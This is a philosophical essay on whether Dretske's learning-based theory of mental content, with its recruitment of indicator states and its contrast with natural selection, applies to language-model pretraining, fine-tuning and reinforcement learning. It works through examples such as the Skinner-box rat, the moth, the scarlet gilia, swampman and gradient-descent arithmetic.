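# Whether self-supervised pretraining is the kind of learning that gives a system's states content

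## Dretske's account of content and the training of language models

The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) held that an animal's internal state comes to mean something when learning gives the state control over the animal's behaviour because of what the state indicates about the world. Language models also learn, first by predicting the next piece of existing text and then, in many cases, from rewards for their own output. The predictive stage may be the kind of learning Dretske required, or only the reward stage may be. The answer bears on whether the models' states are about anything and on what goals, if any, the models have.

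The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or incorrect. For example, a thought that the light is on is correct if the light is on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a theory of content should explain why a thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms and not about the sun shining, or about nothing. Teleological theories, including Dretske's, look for at least part of the explanation in functions, where a feature's function is the effect for which selection, learning or design kept it.

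Dretske's main statement of his account is the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Its subtitle, *Reasons in a World of Causes*, reflects the worry that physical causes seem to leave nothing for beliefs to explain. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, but neuroscience can in principle trace the same walk from nerve impulses to muscle contractions. Dretske replied by separating two kinds of cause, which Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. When the day warms up, a metal strip bends, a circuit closes and the door opens. The warmth is the triggering cause, which explains why the door opened just then. The structuring cause explains why the strip controls the door and not the furnace, and might be that the owner found that an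 open door cools the house. Dretske treated beliefs as structuring causes, so what a state means should help to explain why the animal's wiring connects that state to a particular movement.

### Indication

Dretske's account builds content from indication, a reliable correlation between an internal state and a condition in the world. Things outside the head can also be indicators, as when smoke indicates fire or an unusually wide tree ring indicates a year of vigorous growth. On Stich's (1990) reading in *Building Belief*, the indicator must depend on the condition rather than merely coincide with it, so that the indicator would not have occurred without the condition. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F, because the reading would have been the same had the other room been cold.

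How strict must the correlation be? Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of an earlier book, gave a formal definition for the closely related notion of information. Let r be a signal and k whatever the receiver already knows about the source. Then r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Dretske argued that a signal carries the information that s is F only if it makes the probability that s is F equal to 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, but less than 0.9 probable that s is both. It would then carry each piece of information but not their conjunction. Information passed along a chain of good but imperfect copies would also be lost at some point, even though each link met the threshold. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske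 on Explaining Behavior*, attributes the same standard to the 1988 book, with certain background conditions held fixed. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation.

Relativizing indication to background conditions makes the standard much easier to meet. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors press doorbells, but not in one where animals regularly lean on the button. Dretske accepted that an animal's indicators often hold only under local conditions like these. This looser reading is the realistic one for trained networks, since their internal states seldom track anything without exception.

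Indication is not enough for content, for two reasons. First, one state can indicate several things at once. A wide ring in a tree from a dry region, for example, indicates heavy rainfall as well as vigorous growth. Second, a state cannot indicate something false. If a state C occurs only when a condition F holds, C cannot occur falsely, and if C sometimes occurs without F, it does not strictly indicate F in those surroundings. Beliefs can be false, so they must involve more than indication.

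### The rat, the light and the lever

On Dretske's account, learning supplies the rest of what a state needs to have content. Suppose an experimenter puts a hungry rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a light and a lever. The experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and connects the lever to a food dispenser, so pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. Let F be the light's being on and M the movement of pressing the lever. When the light is on, the rat's visual system enters a state C, which indicates F. Before training, C has no influence on M.

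Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food, whereas pressing in the dark brings none. Over repeated trials, C comes to cause M. C gains this control because it indicates the light, and whether pressing brings food depends on the light. Other brain states also occur during training, perhaps including one that indicates a noise in the corridor, but that state gains no control over pressing because food does not depend on the noise.

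Dretske called this process recruitment. Learning recruits C as a cause of M because C indicates F, and C thereby acquires the function of indicating F. In his terms, an indicator of F that has this function is a representation of F. A thermostat's metal strip has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer put it there for that purpose. The rat's C acquires its function without an engineer, which is why Dretske thought the case could explain meaning without presupposing someone else's thoughts.

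Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks the requirement into three conditions, which in the letters used here come to this:

1. Internal states of type C correlate with a feature F of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type M when it is in a C-state.
3. This learning happens in part because C-states correlate with F.

Condition 3 matters most. If a surgeon joined two randomly chosen sites in a rat's brain and happened to connect C to M, the rat would press when the light came on, just as the trained rat does. But the correlation between C and the light would have played no part in producing the connection, so on Dretske's account C would not have acquired the function of indicating the light. Dretske also denied that natural selection alone gives an animal beliefs, even though it favours useful connections.

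On this view content depends on history, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Ludwig imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. It would seem natural to explain this person's actions by citing reasons, but Dretske's account rules that out because the person has no past in which learning could have recruited any internal state. Ludwig also objects that by the time C has the function of indicating F, C already causes M, so the connection was brought about by the earlier fact that C indicated F, not by the function. The timing objection seems right, and it weakens Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour. It does less to weaken his claim that states get their content through recruitment, which is what matters for language models.

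### How error becomes possible

Suppose that after training, a flash of reflected sunlight puts the rat into state C while the light in the cage is off. The rat presses and gets nothing. The flash does not change the history that gave C its function, so C still has the function of indicating that the light is on, and its failure to do so here is misrepresentation. Dretske's earlier book gave an account with the same structure, in which learning develops a type of internal state to carry a certain kind of information. That information fixes the content of every later instance of the state, and a false belief is an instance that fails to carry it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong in the same sense, because people installed it to show the fuel level.

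The explanation of error depends on an account of which function C has, and Stich raised a difficulty with this that Dretske's critics have often returned to. In the Skinner box, C indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed the switch, that the lever now works, that pressing it will produce a piece of rat food, and even that the power grid is running. Stich is willing to set the grid aside, but he sees no principled way to choose among several of the others, and the choice affects when the rat counts as mistaken. If the light comes on but the dispenser has jammed, the rat is mistaken if C represents that pressing will produce food, but not if C represents that the light is on.

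Dretske's answer, which Lockery and Stich quote and then test, is that of all the things C indicates, it represents the one that explains why C came to cause M. Their test case is a bird that eats monarch butterflies, finds them foul because of a poison they store, and learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. Strictly, the presence of *poisonous* monarchs explains the avoidance, since only those made the bird ill, so the bird's state should represent poisonous monarchs and not monarchs in general. Lockery and Stich think this makes the content too narrow. If the rat is rewarded for only some of its presses while the light is on, the same reasoning implies that C represents only the flashes of light that went with food, though the rat has plainly learned about the light. The alternative is to let C represent whatever sets it off. Then viceroys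 fall within its content, so the bird that avoids one has made no mistake, and the account again leaves no room for error.

Stich adds a case in which even what the state indicates is unsettled. Viceroys are common at one end of a region and become gradually rarer towards the other end, where there are none. The bird's state indicates "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common and "monarch" where there are none, but there is no point in between at which the indication changes from one to the other.

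Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske described something real in animals, but that it is too coarse to serve as a model of human belief, which distinguishes thinking "a monarch" from thinking "a monarch or a viceroy". That is a fair reading of their examples. The examples show that a record of which outputs succeeded can fit several contents equally well, and that something else must determine which is right, but they do not show that recruited states have no content.

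### Belief and desire

Dretske took the idea that beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer" from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. He defined a belief as an internal state that has come to control output because of what it indicates about external conditions when it works properly. The rat's state C meets this definition, or at least counts as a proto-belief. On Lockery and Stich's reading, Dretske thought the only major difference between C and a person's belief that there is beer in the fridge is that the person has many more such states, in a much richer network.

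Ludwig points out that this network causes trouble for Dretske's account. A belief that someone has insulted you may lead to a blow, a witty reply, a plan of revenge or nothing, depending on what else you believe and want, whereas the rat's C controls only one movement. Dretske could say that learning recruits a belief for a flexible role rather than a single movement, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement can then still serve as the model of how recruitment works. The same doubt may apply to systems whose internal states affect a very large range of outputs.

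Dretske explains the rat's desire by its receptivity to food. C would not have come to control pressing unless the rat had been receptive to the result of pressing, R. According to Ludwig, Dretske proposes that a pure desire for R is the tendency for a link to form between an indicator and a movement M when performing M while the indicator is present results in R. A rat that wants food is one in which food causes such links to form. The belief helps explain why C, rather than another state, came to control pressing, and the desire helps explain why pressing was the movement C came to control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the idea as the view that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, and notes that Dretske did not develop it into a complete theory of desire. This receptivity is a fact about how a system learns and need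 not involve any feeling.

### Operant and classical conditioning

The rat learns by operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an animal's own behaviour make that behaviour more or less likely. A consequence that makes the behaviour more likely in the same circumstances is a reinforcement. Food reinforces pressing in the light, and the experimenter ensures that food comes only if the rat acts.

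Dretske modelled his account on operant conditioning. In classical conditioning, by contrast, one stimulus comes to predict another whatever the animal does. Pavlov rang a bell and then gave his dog meat powder whether or not the dog moved, and in time it salivated at the bell alone. Lockery and Stich point out that the two procedures also differ in the range of behaviour they can shape. An experimenter can use food to teach a rat to press, turn or rear up, whereas in the traditional Pavlovian experiment the learned response is one that the reinforcer already produces by itself, as meat produces saliva. Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) describes classical conditioning as learning to predict and operant conditioning as learning to control, but notes that operant conditioning also depends on learning how the environment works.

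### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. It outputs a probability of coming next for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more.

Before training the parameters are close to random and so are the predictions. The first and longest stage, self-supervised pretraining, uses an enormous collection of existing text. Suppose one document contains the words "the rat pressed the lever", and treat each word as one token. The network receives "the rat pressed the" and assigns, say, a probability of 0.02 to "lever". The text itself contains the right answer, so no person has to label anything. The gap between the network's probabilities and the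 token that actually follows is the prediction error, and the measure of it for one token is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 1 gives zero. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of that token means lowering the probability of others.

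In gradient descent, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how much a tiny change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size, the new θ is θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The network's last layer computes a score for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes the actual token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the actual token is "lever", with a probability of 0.02, and "button" has a probability of 0.30, the push is 0.98 upward on "lever" and 0.30 downward on "button". Backpropagation carries these pushes back through the earlier layers, where they change the internal states that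 the network forms in response to text. In practice, each step averages over a large batch of tokens, and training repeats the step a great many times.

Rothschild classes pretraining as supervised learning, in which a system learns from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. In pretraining, the correct outputs come automatically from raw text. Butlin notes that in supervised learning generally, the feedback specifies the correct output for the input just given, and the system's outputs don't affect the inputs that follow. Both are true of pretraining. If a document reads "the rat pressed the lever", the next input continues with "lever" whichever token the network rated most likely after "the rat pressed the".

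A network that has only been pretrained is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since documents contain both.

To turn a pretrained network into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the network to predict the replies token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is different and far smaller. The resulting model already answers questions like an assistant, although its training has not yet involved any reward.

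Reinforcement learning comes next, and here the network produces the text itself. It generates a reply by drawing tokens from its own probabilities, and each token becomes part of its next input. The finished reply receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then changes the parameters to make replies with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. In the simplest version, each step follows the gradient of the reply's log-probability, multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average.

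The reward can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of replies to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each reply a score, and in a common formula the probability that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model can then score millions of replies that no person has read. Developers generally add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with, because training against an imperfect reward model tends to produce high-scoring replies that read badly.

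For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer. It compares the solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers use the same method for longer tasks in which the model searches files or runs commands, so an early output changes what the model reads later.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use instructive feedback, which supplies the correct output regardless of what the system produced. A reward is evaluative feedback, which scores the system's output without supplying the correct one. (Rothschild uses "evaluative feedback" more broadly, to include the signal that drives supervised learning.) Most chat systems in public use are reward-trained assistants, meaning base models that have gone through reinforcement learning, usually after supervised fine-tuning. Nearly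 all the text they learned from, however, came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning starts from the internal states formed in that stage.

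## Why Dretske denied that natural selection gives beliefs, and where gradient descent falls

Many animals respond usefully to their surroundings without having learned to. One of Dretske's examples in *Explaining Behavior* is a moth that hears the ultrasonic cries of hunting bats and turns away. An internal state C indicates a bat and causes the evasive movement M, and moths have this wiring because it kept their ancestors alive. Dretske held that the rat that learns to press the lever has at least a simple kind of belief and the moth does not, though the two cases look much alike. People often compare the training of neural networks to evolution, and if the comparison is close enough, his argument that the moth lacks beliefs also counts against language models having them.

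### The argument from selection

The argument runs as follows.

1. A state is a belief only if what it indicates helps to explain why it causes this individual's movements.
2. In the moth, C causes M because the moth's genes built its nervous system that way.
3. Natural selection explains why there are now moths with such genes. Ancestors with the wiring escaped more bats and left more offspring, and they escaped because C indicated bats.
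4. An explanation of why a population contains only individuals of one kind does not explain why any particular member is of that kind.
5. So the fact that C indicates bats explains why moths with this wiring exist, but not why C causes M in this moth.
6. So this moth's C is not a belief.

The fourth step is the one critics dispute. It relies on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated in 1984 with a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. If the school admitted only children who passed a reading test, the test explains why the room contains no weaker readers, but not why Sam, one of the children, reads as well as he does. Sam's lessons explain that. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, which cites Sober, says that natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, while development produces the trait in each individual.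 The rat is like Sam because its C had no influence on pressing before training, and the food changed that in the rat itself.

Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, replied that the classroom is a poor model of evolution. An admissions test selects once, among children who can already read, whereas natural selection acts repeatedly on its own results. Suppose a useful piece of wiring needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million. If neither spreads, both will arise together in about one birth in a trillion. But if the first is useful by itself and selection spreads it through the whole population, the second will complete the wiring in about one birth in a million. Selection then helps to explain how the wiring came to exist, as well as how it became common.

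Sober defended his original claim in 1995, and the two positions are closer than they look. Neander seems right about where complex wiring comes from, but Dretske can still claim, more narrowly, that this moth got its wiring from its parents' genes and that no bat ever altered its connection between C and M.

### The scarlet gilia

Dretske's 1999 article *Machines, Plants and Animals* extends the reasoning from belief to purposeful action. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes its central requirement: "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske's example of something that fails this requirement is the scarlet gilia, a North American wildflower. Its red blossoms turn paler in midsummer, at about the time the hummingbirds that visit them leave, and the moths that remain prefer pale flowers. As Butlin points out, the plant must have some internal state that correlates with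 the season and causes the change. It therefore has an indicator that controls an output in a way that benefits the plant.

Botanists say that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske thought this phrase was inappropriate, because the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. By contrast, a rat that stopped getting food for pressing its lever would eventually stop pressing it.

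Evolution can still contribute to content. Bauer notes that when Dretske wrote about representation rather than purpose, he accepted that natural processes can give a state a function. On that view, an evolved state can have the function of indicating something and can fail to do so, although it is not a belief and does not give the organism a reason to act. So even if gradient descent is a kind of selection, a network's states might still be correct or incorrect. But they would lack the further feature that interested Dretske, content that explains what the system does.

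Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection even gives features functions. According to Butlin, Nicholas Shea holds that features can acquire functions through either natural selection or learning from feedback, since in both cases they persist because of their effects. Bauer quotes Davies, who holds that designers' intentions fix the functions of artefacts but nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. Dretske's position is between these two.

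### Thermostats and Dennett's objection

The argument from selection does not apply to the thermostat, because no population of thermostats competed to survive. An engineer connected this particular metal strip to this particular furnace because the strip bends with the temperature, so what the strip indicates does explain why it controls the furnace in this individual device. Dretske needed another reason to exclude the thermostat, which was that its function comes from the engineer's thoughts.

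Dennett's *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) questioned the special place Dretske gave to learning. It appeared in *Dretske and His Critics*, in which Dretske replied to each contributor. As Butlin summarises the objection, it is unclear why learning must set up the relation between the environment, the internal state and the behaviour, when evolution or design could set up the same relation. A moth, a thermostat and a rat may all have equally reliable connections, and nobody could tell from how those connections work today whether evolution, design or learning produced them.

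One argument for the learning requirement is that without it, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin calls this argument simple but unsatisfying, and it is hard to see how it could persuade someone who doubts the requirement. He finds a little more support in autonomy, a concept he takes from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. An autonomous system is partly independent of what its designers knew, or more generally of the information that went into its initial form. He then grants Dretske the requirement without claiming to have fully justified it.

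Autonomy separates Dretske's cases correctly. The information behind the moth's response was in its genes before it hatched, and the information behind the thermostat's was in the engineer's plan. The rat had to find out from its own interactions with the box that pressing works when the light is on. Autonomy is a better reason for the learning requirement than the argument from selection, because it applies to both evolution and design.

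### Dretske on artificial intelligence

Dretske had long doubted that computers could think, and in 1985 he held that even the most sophisticated machines lacked something essential to a rational agent. He went further in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), where, according to Butlin, he argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial is a product of learning.

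Butlin finds the 1993 claim surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, the neural networks of the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if "artificial" describes the connection between a state and an output rather than the machine that contains it. A connection is then artificial if an engineer installs it, but not if the machine forms it through its own learning, even if people built the machine. On this reading, a language model is an artificial object, but any intelligence it has is not artificial, so the 1993 claim does not rule out asking what its states are about.

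*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply printed alongside Dretske's article, distinguishes between a system acquiring a new representational state and an existing state becoming representational. The rat's C, for example, was already there before training gave it a function. A builder could therefore give a machine states that would predictably come to represent particular things once the machine began to interact with its environment. Suppose a robot left the factory with a red-light detector weakly connected to its brakes. If experience at crossings then strengthened the connection, the detector would acquire its content in the way Dretske required, even though the engineer had foreseen the outcome. The reply presents this as a way to keep both Dretske's general approach and a more modest version of AI's original ambition.

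### Selection and conditioning as one kind of process

Dretske's line between learning and evolution may look arbitrary if the two work in the same way. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose theory of operant conditioning Dretske used as his model, thought they do. He held that natural selection prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past, and that conditioning partly makes up for this by letting consequences select new behaviour within the organism's lifetime.

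Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, accept the parallel but use it for the opposite purpose. They argue that each theory describes a random generator followed by a filter. In evolution, mutation generates variants and selection filters them, just as in conditioning an untrained animal produces random responses and reinforcement filters those. Both theories also assume that change comes in small steps and that only actual events can affect the outcome. A river that will dry up next week does not affect which fish are fit today, and a merely possible reward does not affect a rat's habits.

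Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask why biologists keep Darwin's theory when psychologists gave up Skinner's long ago. They conclude that Skinner's theory is false, because learning is not just association, and that Darwin's is empty, because it contains no workable account of how the filter operates. Few biologists have accepted their conclusion about Darwin, but someone can reject it and still accept the parallel between the two theories.

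Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini draw the parallel by treating an animal's tendencies to respond as a population in which some members grow stronger and others weaker. That is a reasonable description of the rat, but all those tendencies belong to one animal, which survives the process and is different afterwards. When bats remove the moths that lack the wiring, the surviving moths stay as they were. Sober's distinction concerns whether an individual changes, so it can hold even if the same generate-and-filter mechanism is at work in both cases, and the parallel need not undermine Dretske.

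### Gradient descent as a change in one network

Pretraining changes the parameters of a single network, usually with no rival networks to eliminate. By Sober's distinction, this is a change in an individual, and it is easy to show that a state's correlations drive that change.

Suppose that a state C becomes active when the subject of a sentence is plural. Let a be the strength of its activity, and let w be the weight that connects it to the score of the token "are". Let p be the probability the network gives to "are" on these occasions, which for simplicity stays the same from one occasion to the next. When "are" does come next, gradient descent changes w by ηa(1 − p), where η is the step size. When another token comes next, it changes w by −ηap. If "are" follows on a fraction q of the occasions when C is active, the average change is

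Δw = ηa[q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = ηa(q − p).

If "are" follows 30 per cent of the time (q = 0.30) and the network gives it a probability of 0.05 (p = 0.05), the difference is 0.25 and the connection grows until p reaches 0.30. If "are" were no more likely when a state was active than the network already predicted, q would equal p and the state would gain no further control over the score, like the rat's state that indicates a noise in the corridor. The connection between C and "are" therefore forms because of what C correlates with, as recruitment requires, and it forms within this one network rather than across a population of networks.

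Butlin reaches the same verdict about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that also learned by gradient descent. Patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas come to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin does not deny that the network meets Dretske's conditions, but he counts this against Dretske's theory of agency because he does not think AlexNet is an agent.

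Gradient descent is also less like evolution than the rat's training is. The rat has to try pressing before food can reinforce it, just as a mutation has to occur before selection can favour it. In pretraining, backpropagation calculates which way to move each weight, without trying out variants to see which does best. The network also differs from the thermostat, because its engineers chose the architecture, the text and the loss but did not decide that C should raise the score of "are", and they usually don't know that it does.

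### Evolution strategies and the choice of checkpoints

Not all training is so easy to classify. In the methods called evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of a network and adds small random changes to the weights of each. It then scores the copies on a task and moves the original network towards those that scored well. In 2025 researchers used an evolution strategy in place of the usual reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. With N copies, the update is

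new θ = θ + (α / Nσ) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) εᵢ,

where θ stands for the original weights, εᵢ is the random direction of copy i, σ is the size of the random changes, Rᵢ is the copy's score, R̄ is the average score and α sets the step size.

For a single weight w, the program might make two copies, one with w raised by 0.1 and the other with w lowered by 0.1. If they score 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, the score rises by 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is 1 and the program raises w by α. With many copies and small random changes, the update approximates a step of gradient descent on the average score, although the program never calculates a gradient.

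Whether this is selection or learning depends on whether we follow the copies or the original network. The copies are like moths, since none of them changes and the program discards them all after scoring them. The original network is like the rat, since it persists and its weights change. If a state C correlates with some condition F, and copies in which C has more influence on an output M score better for that reason, then the original network moves towards giving C more influence. So the process meets Dretske's requirement if we follow the original.

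The genetic algorithm, a closely related method, has no such original. It keeps the best-scoring copies, changes them at random, and repeats. Each surviving network got its latest connections from a random change unrelated to F, and the scoring determined only that it survived. Applied strictly, the argument from selection implies that the winning network has no beliefs.

But the two methods could arrive at nearly the same weights by using the same scores on the same tasks, and it is odd for content to depend on whether a program averages its copies or keeps the best of them. Neander's reply is strong here. After thousands of rounds, almost every connection in the winning network is there because earlier networks with it did better, so it would be artificial to say that F explains only which networks survived. Dretske could accept the odd result, since he already thinks content depends on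 history. Dennett could fairly take it as evidence that the distinction between selection and learning matters less than Dretske supposed.

Developers save checkpoints of a network's weights at intervals during training, and they sometimes test these and release the one that scores highest. If they save twenty and release the seventeenth, the test explains why the public uses that version, but not why C raises the score of "are" in it. The earlier training explains that. Like the school's admissions test, this test neither adds nor removes content. If developers instead generated an enormous number of random networks and kept the best without training any, the chosen network's whole history would be selection, and on Dretske's argument it would have no beliefs.

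### Copied weights and frozen weights

A deployed language model runs as many copies. Each copy starts with a complete set of weights that it did nothing to acquire, like a moth with its genes. If Dretske's argument rules out beliefs in the moth because its wiring was ready-made, it may seem to rule them out in every deployed copy too, however the original model learned.

The connections arose differently, however. The mutation that gave the moth's ancestors their wiring had nothing to do with bats. Bats mattered only afterwards, when they affected which moths left offspring. In the network, C's correlation with plural subjects changed the weight. So C raises the score of "are" in a particular copy because the copy reproduces a connection that C's correlations made. A closer animal parallel would be a rat whose pups were born with the connection that the rat had learned in the Skinner box.

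Dretske's account was not made for animals that inherit what their parents learned, and it does not clearly settle whether those pups would have beliefs about the light. His emphasis on the individual's own history suggests that they would not, at least until they had learned something themselves. But his reason for caring about history suggests that they might, since what C indicates does explain why C causes pressing in the pups.

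A further reason to accept copies of networks is that large training runs already depend on copying. Engineers commonly keep identical copies of the network on many processors, each of which works through different text. At every step the program combines their gradients and gives all the copies the same new weights. When hardware fails, engineers load saved weights onto other machines and continue. If copying cut a network off from its past, even the network at the end of training would have almost no past of its own. It makes more sense to identify the learner with the continuing series of weights than with any one piece of hardware. On that view, a deployed copy is a branch of the system that learned.

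Most deployed copies are also frozen, meaning their weights no longer change. This raises the difficulty about the scarlet gilia again, because a frozen model would give the same output whether or not the output succeeded. If Dretske's remark about the plant were a test of how a system responds to success now, frozen models would fail it.

Butlin considers whether a system is still an agent after its engineers freeze it, so that it no longer learns. On one view, an agent must have the capacity to learn in the right way, so a frozen system is not an agent. Butlin prefers the view that an agent is a system whose outputs have the right kind of cause. On this view a frozen system is still an agent, because past learning still explains what it does. He thinks the standards that apply to a system's activity come from its history, and that a theory of agency should start from what makes an output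 an action. He adds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

The same reasoning applies to content, which also depends on how a connection came about. We ordinarily think, too, that a patient who can no longer form new memories keeps the beliefs formed before the illness. Dretske's remark about the plant is therefore better read as being about its past. The effects of this plant's own colour changes never helped shape the mechanism that produces them, whereas the frozen network's earlier predictions, and their errors, did shape its weights.

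### The price of a historical view

Any view that makes content depend on the past must address cases like Ludwig's five-minute-old person, who seems to act for reasons. The best known is the swampman, which Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical replica of a living man. The replica walks and talks as the man does, but it has learned nothing and has no ancestors. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Neander among those whose theories the case threatens.

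The case has an exact counterpart for networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file of weights identical to a trained model's. This will never occur in practice, because a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. But if it did, the two models would give the same probabilities for every text. On Dretske's account, the trained model's states would have content and the accidental model's would not. An ordinary copy of the trained model differs from the accidental one because its weights were copied from the original and don't match by chance.

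Butlin accepts this kind of result and says that a swampman would not immediately be an agent. The best argument for his answer concerns error. Suppose C becomes active when the subject of a sentence is singular. In the trained network we can call this a mistake, because C gained its influence through its correlation with plural subjects. In the accidental network C has no such history, and it is hard to find anything else that would make it C's function to indicate plural subjects rather than whatever happens to activate it.

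If this answer is right, a researcher could study both files of weights completely, predict all their outputs and find no difference between them, but would still need the record of how each came to exist to say whether its states were about anything. That is a serious objection for someone who wants content to explain what a network does now. It is less serious for someone who wants to know why the network has the connections it has, which is the question Dretske asked about the rat.

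The accidental network could still acquire content. If developers trained it on new text, the training would begin to adjust its connections according to what its states correlate with, and those states would start to acquire functions. The network would then be much like the machine in the 1993 reply to Dretske, whose states already exist but come to represent something only once learning begins.

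## Which features of conditioning give a state its content

Training can give a network's states content only if it is learning of the right kind, and Dretske explained that kind mainly through one example, a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The example combines five features that can occur separately:

1. The change happens in an individual, during its own existence.
2. An internal state C gains control over an output M, while the system's other states do not.
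3. C gains this control because it indicates some condition F.
4. The system's own output has consequences, and these drive the change.
5. The system is receptive to those consequences as a reward.

The first three features make up Butlin's version of the requirement, which does not mention consequences or reward. If content also requires the last two, only learning from the results of one's own behaviour can produce it. Otherwise, the last two may only reflect Dretske's choice of example or his account of desire.

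Dretske required the change to happen in an individual because this separates the rat from the moth, whose wiring came from its parents' genes. Selective control matters because a change in behavior need not make any state meaningful. A stimulant might make a rat press its lever more often in light and dark alike, but no state that indicates the light would have gained any influence over pressing. The third condition excludes the surgeon who happens to join C to M, because the surgeon's reasons have nothing to do with the light. Lockery and Stich reproduce a diagram from *Explaining Behavior* that combines these points and gives food no role. In it, C indicates F, C causes M, and C's indicating F explains why C causes M.

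### Classical conditioning

In classical conditioning, the animal's behavior doesn't affect what it gets, so this kind of learning is the natural test of whether the consequences of behavior matter to a state's content. Lockery and Stich turned to it partly because neuroscientists in 1989 understood its mechanism much better than that of operant conditioning. To use this knowledge to assess Dretske's account, they first had to show that the account covered both kinds of learning.

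They draw the two procedures side by side, showing the possible connections before training and the actual ones afterwards. In the operant drawing, the experimenter has linked a reinforcing event R to one of several movements, and the link holds only while the light is on. In the classical drawing, the experimenter has linked R to a stimulus, and there is only one movement, which R already produces by itself. In both drawings, just one of the animal's indicators controls a movement after training.

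In terms of probabilities, the rat learns because

P(food | press, light on) > P(food | press, light off),

and Pavlov's dog learns because

P(meat | bell) > P(meat | no bell).

Only the rat's inequality includes the animal's movement. But in both cases a stimulus makes a difference to whether R occurs, and the state that indicates this stimulus gains control of the movement. So in the dog, as in the rat, this state came to cause the movement when other states did not because of what it indicates. Lockery and Stich conclude that classical conditioning fits Dretske's account just as well as operant conditioning does.

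A 1968 experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla supports them. He gave rats shocks with a probability of 0.4 during a tone. When shocks never came without the tone, the rats learned to fear it. When shocks were equally probable without the tone, the rats learned little or no fear of it, although tone and shock had occurred together just as often. So the rats' learning depended on whether the tone was informative about shocks, as the third condition requires, and not just on how often the two coincided.

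Lockery and Stich's main biological example is *Aplysia*, a sea slug that draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill, and each responds to touch in a particular region. A shock to the tail causes a much stronger withdrawal. Two groups reported in 1983 that when they paired activity in one sensory neuron with tail shock, that neuron came to produce a stronger gill response, while a sensory neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. Later studies located the change at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons. In the model Lockery and Stich describe, another neuron responds to the shock and strengthens only the connection from the sensory neuron whose activity predicted it.

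The slug's connection already existed and only grew stronger, whereas someone had to add the wire between the thermostat and the garage door. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference doesn't matter to Dretske's account, as long as C's indicating F explains why this connection grew stronger and others did not. The same applies to artificial networks, whose connections usually all exist before training begins.

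The slug's reflex is very different from a rat's lever-pressing, and the experiments do not show how operant conditioning works. But Lockery and Stich note that researchers could, in theory, build models of operant conditioning from the mechanisms of classical conditioning. If animals' brains work that way, it would be odd for only one kind of conditioning to give states content.

### Acting for a result

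Dretske's own definition counts salivating as something the dog does, although a defender of the consequence requirement might reply that it isn't. As Lockery and Stich explain, he counted a movement as part of an animal's behaviour when the important cause was inside the animal. The dog's salivating meets this condition because a state of its own brain causes it, while the movement of a rat's paw does not if an experimenter lifts it.

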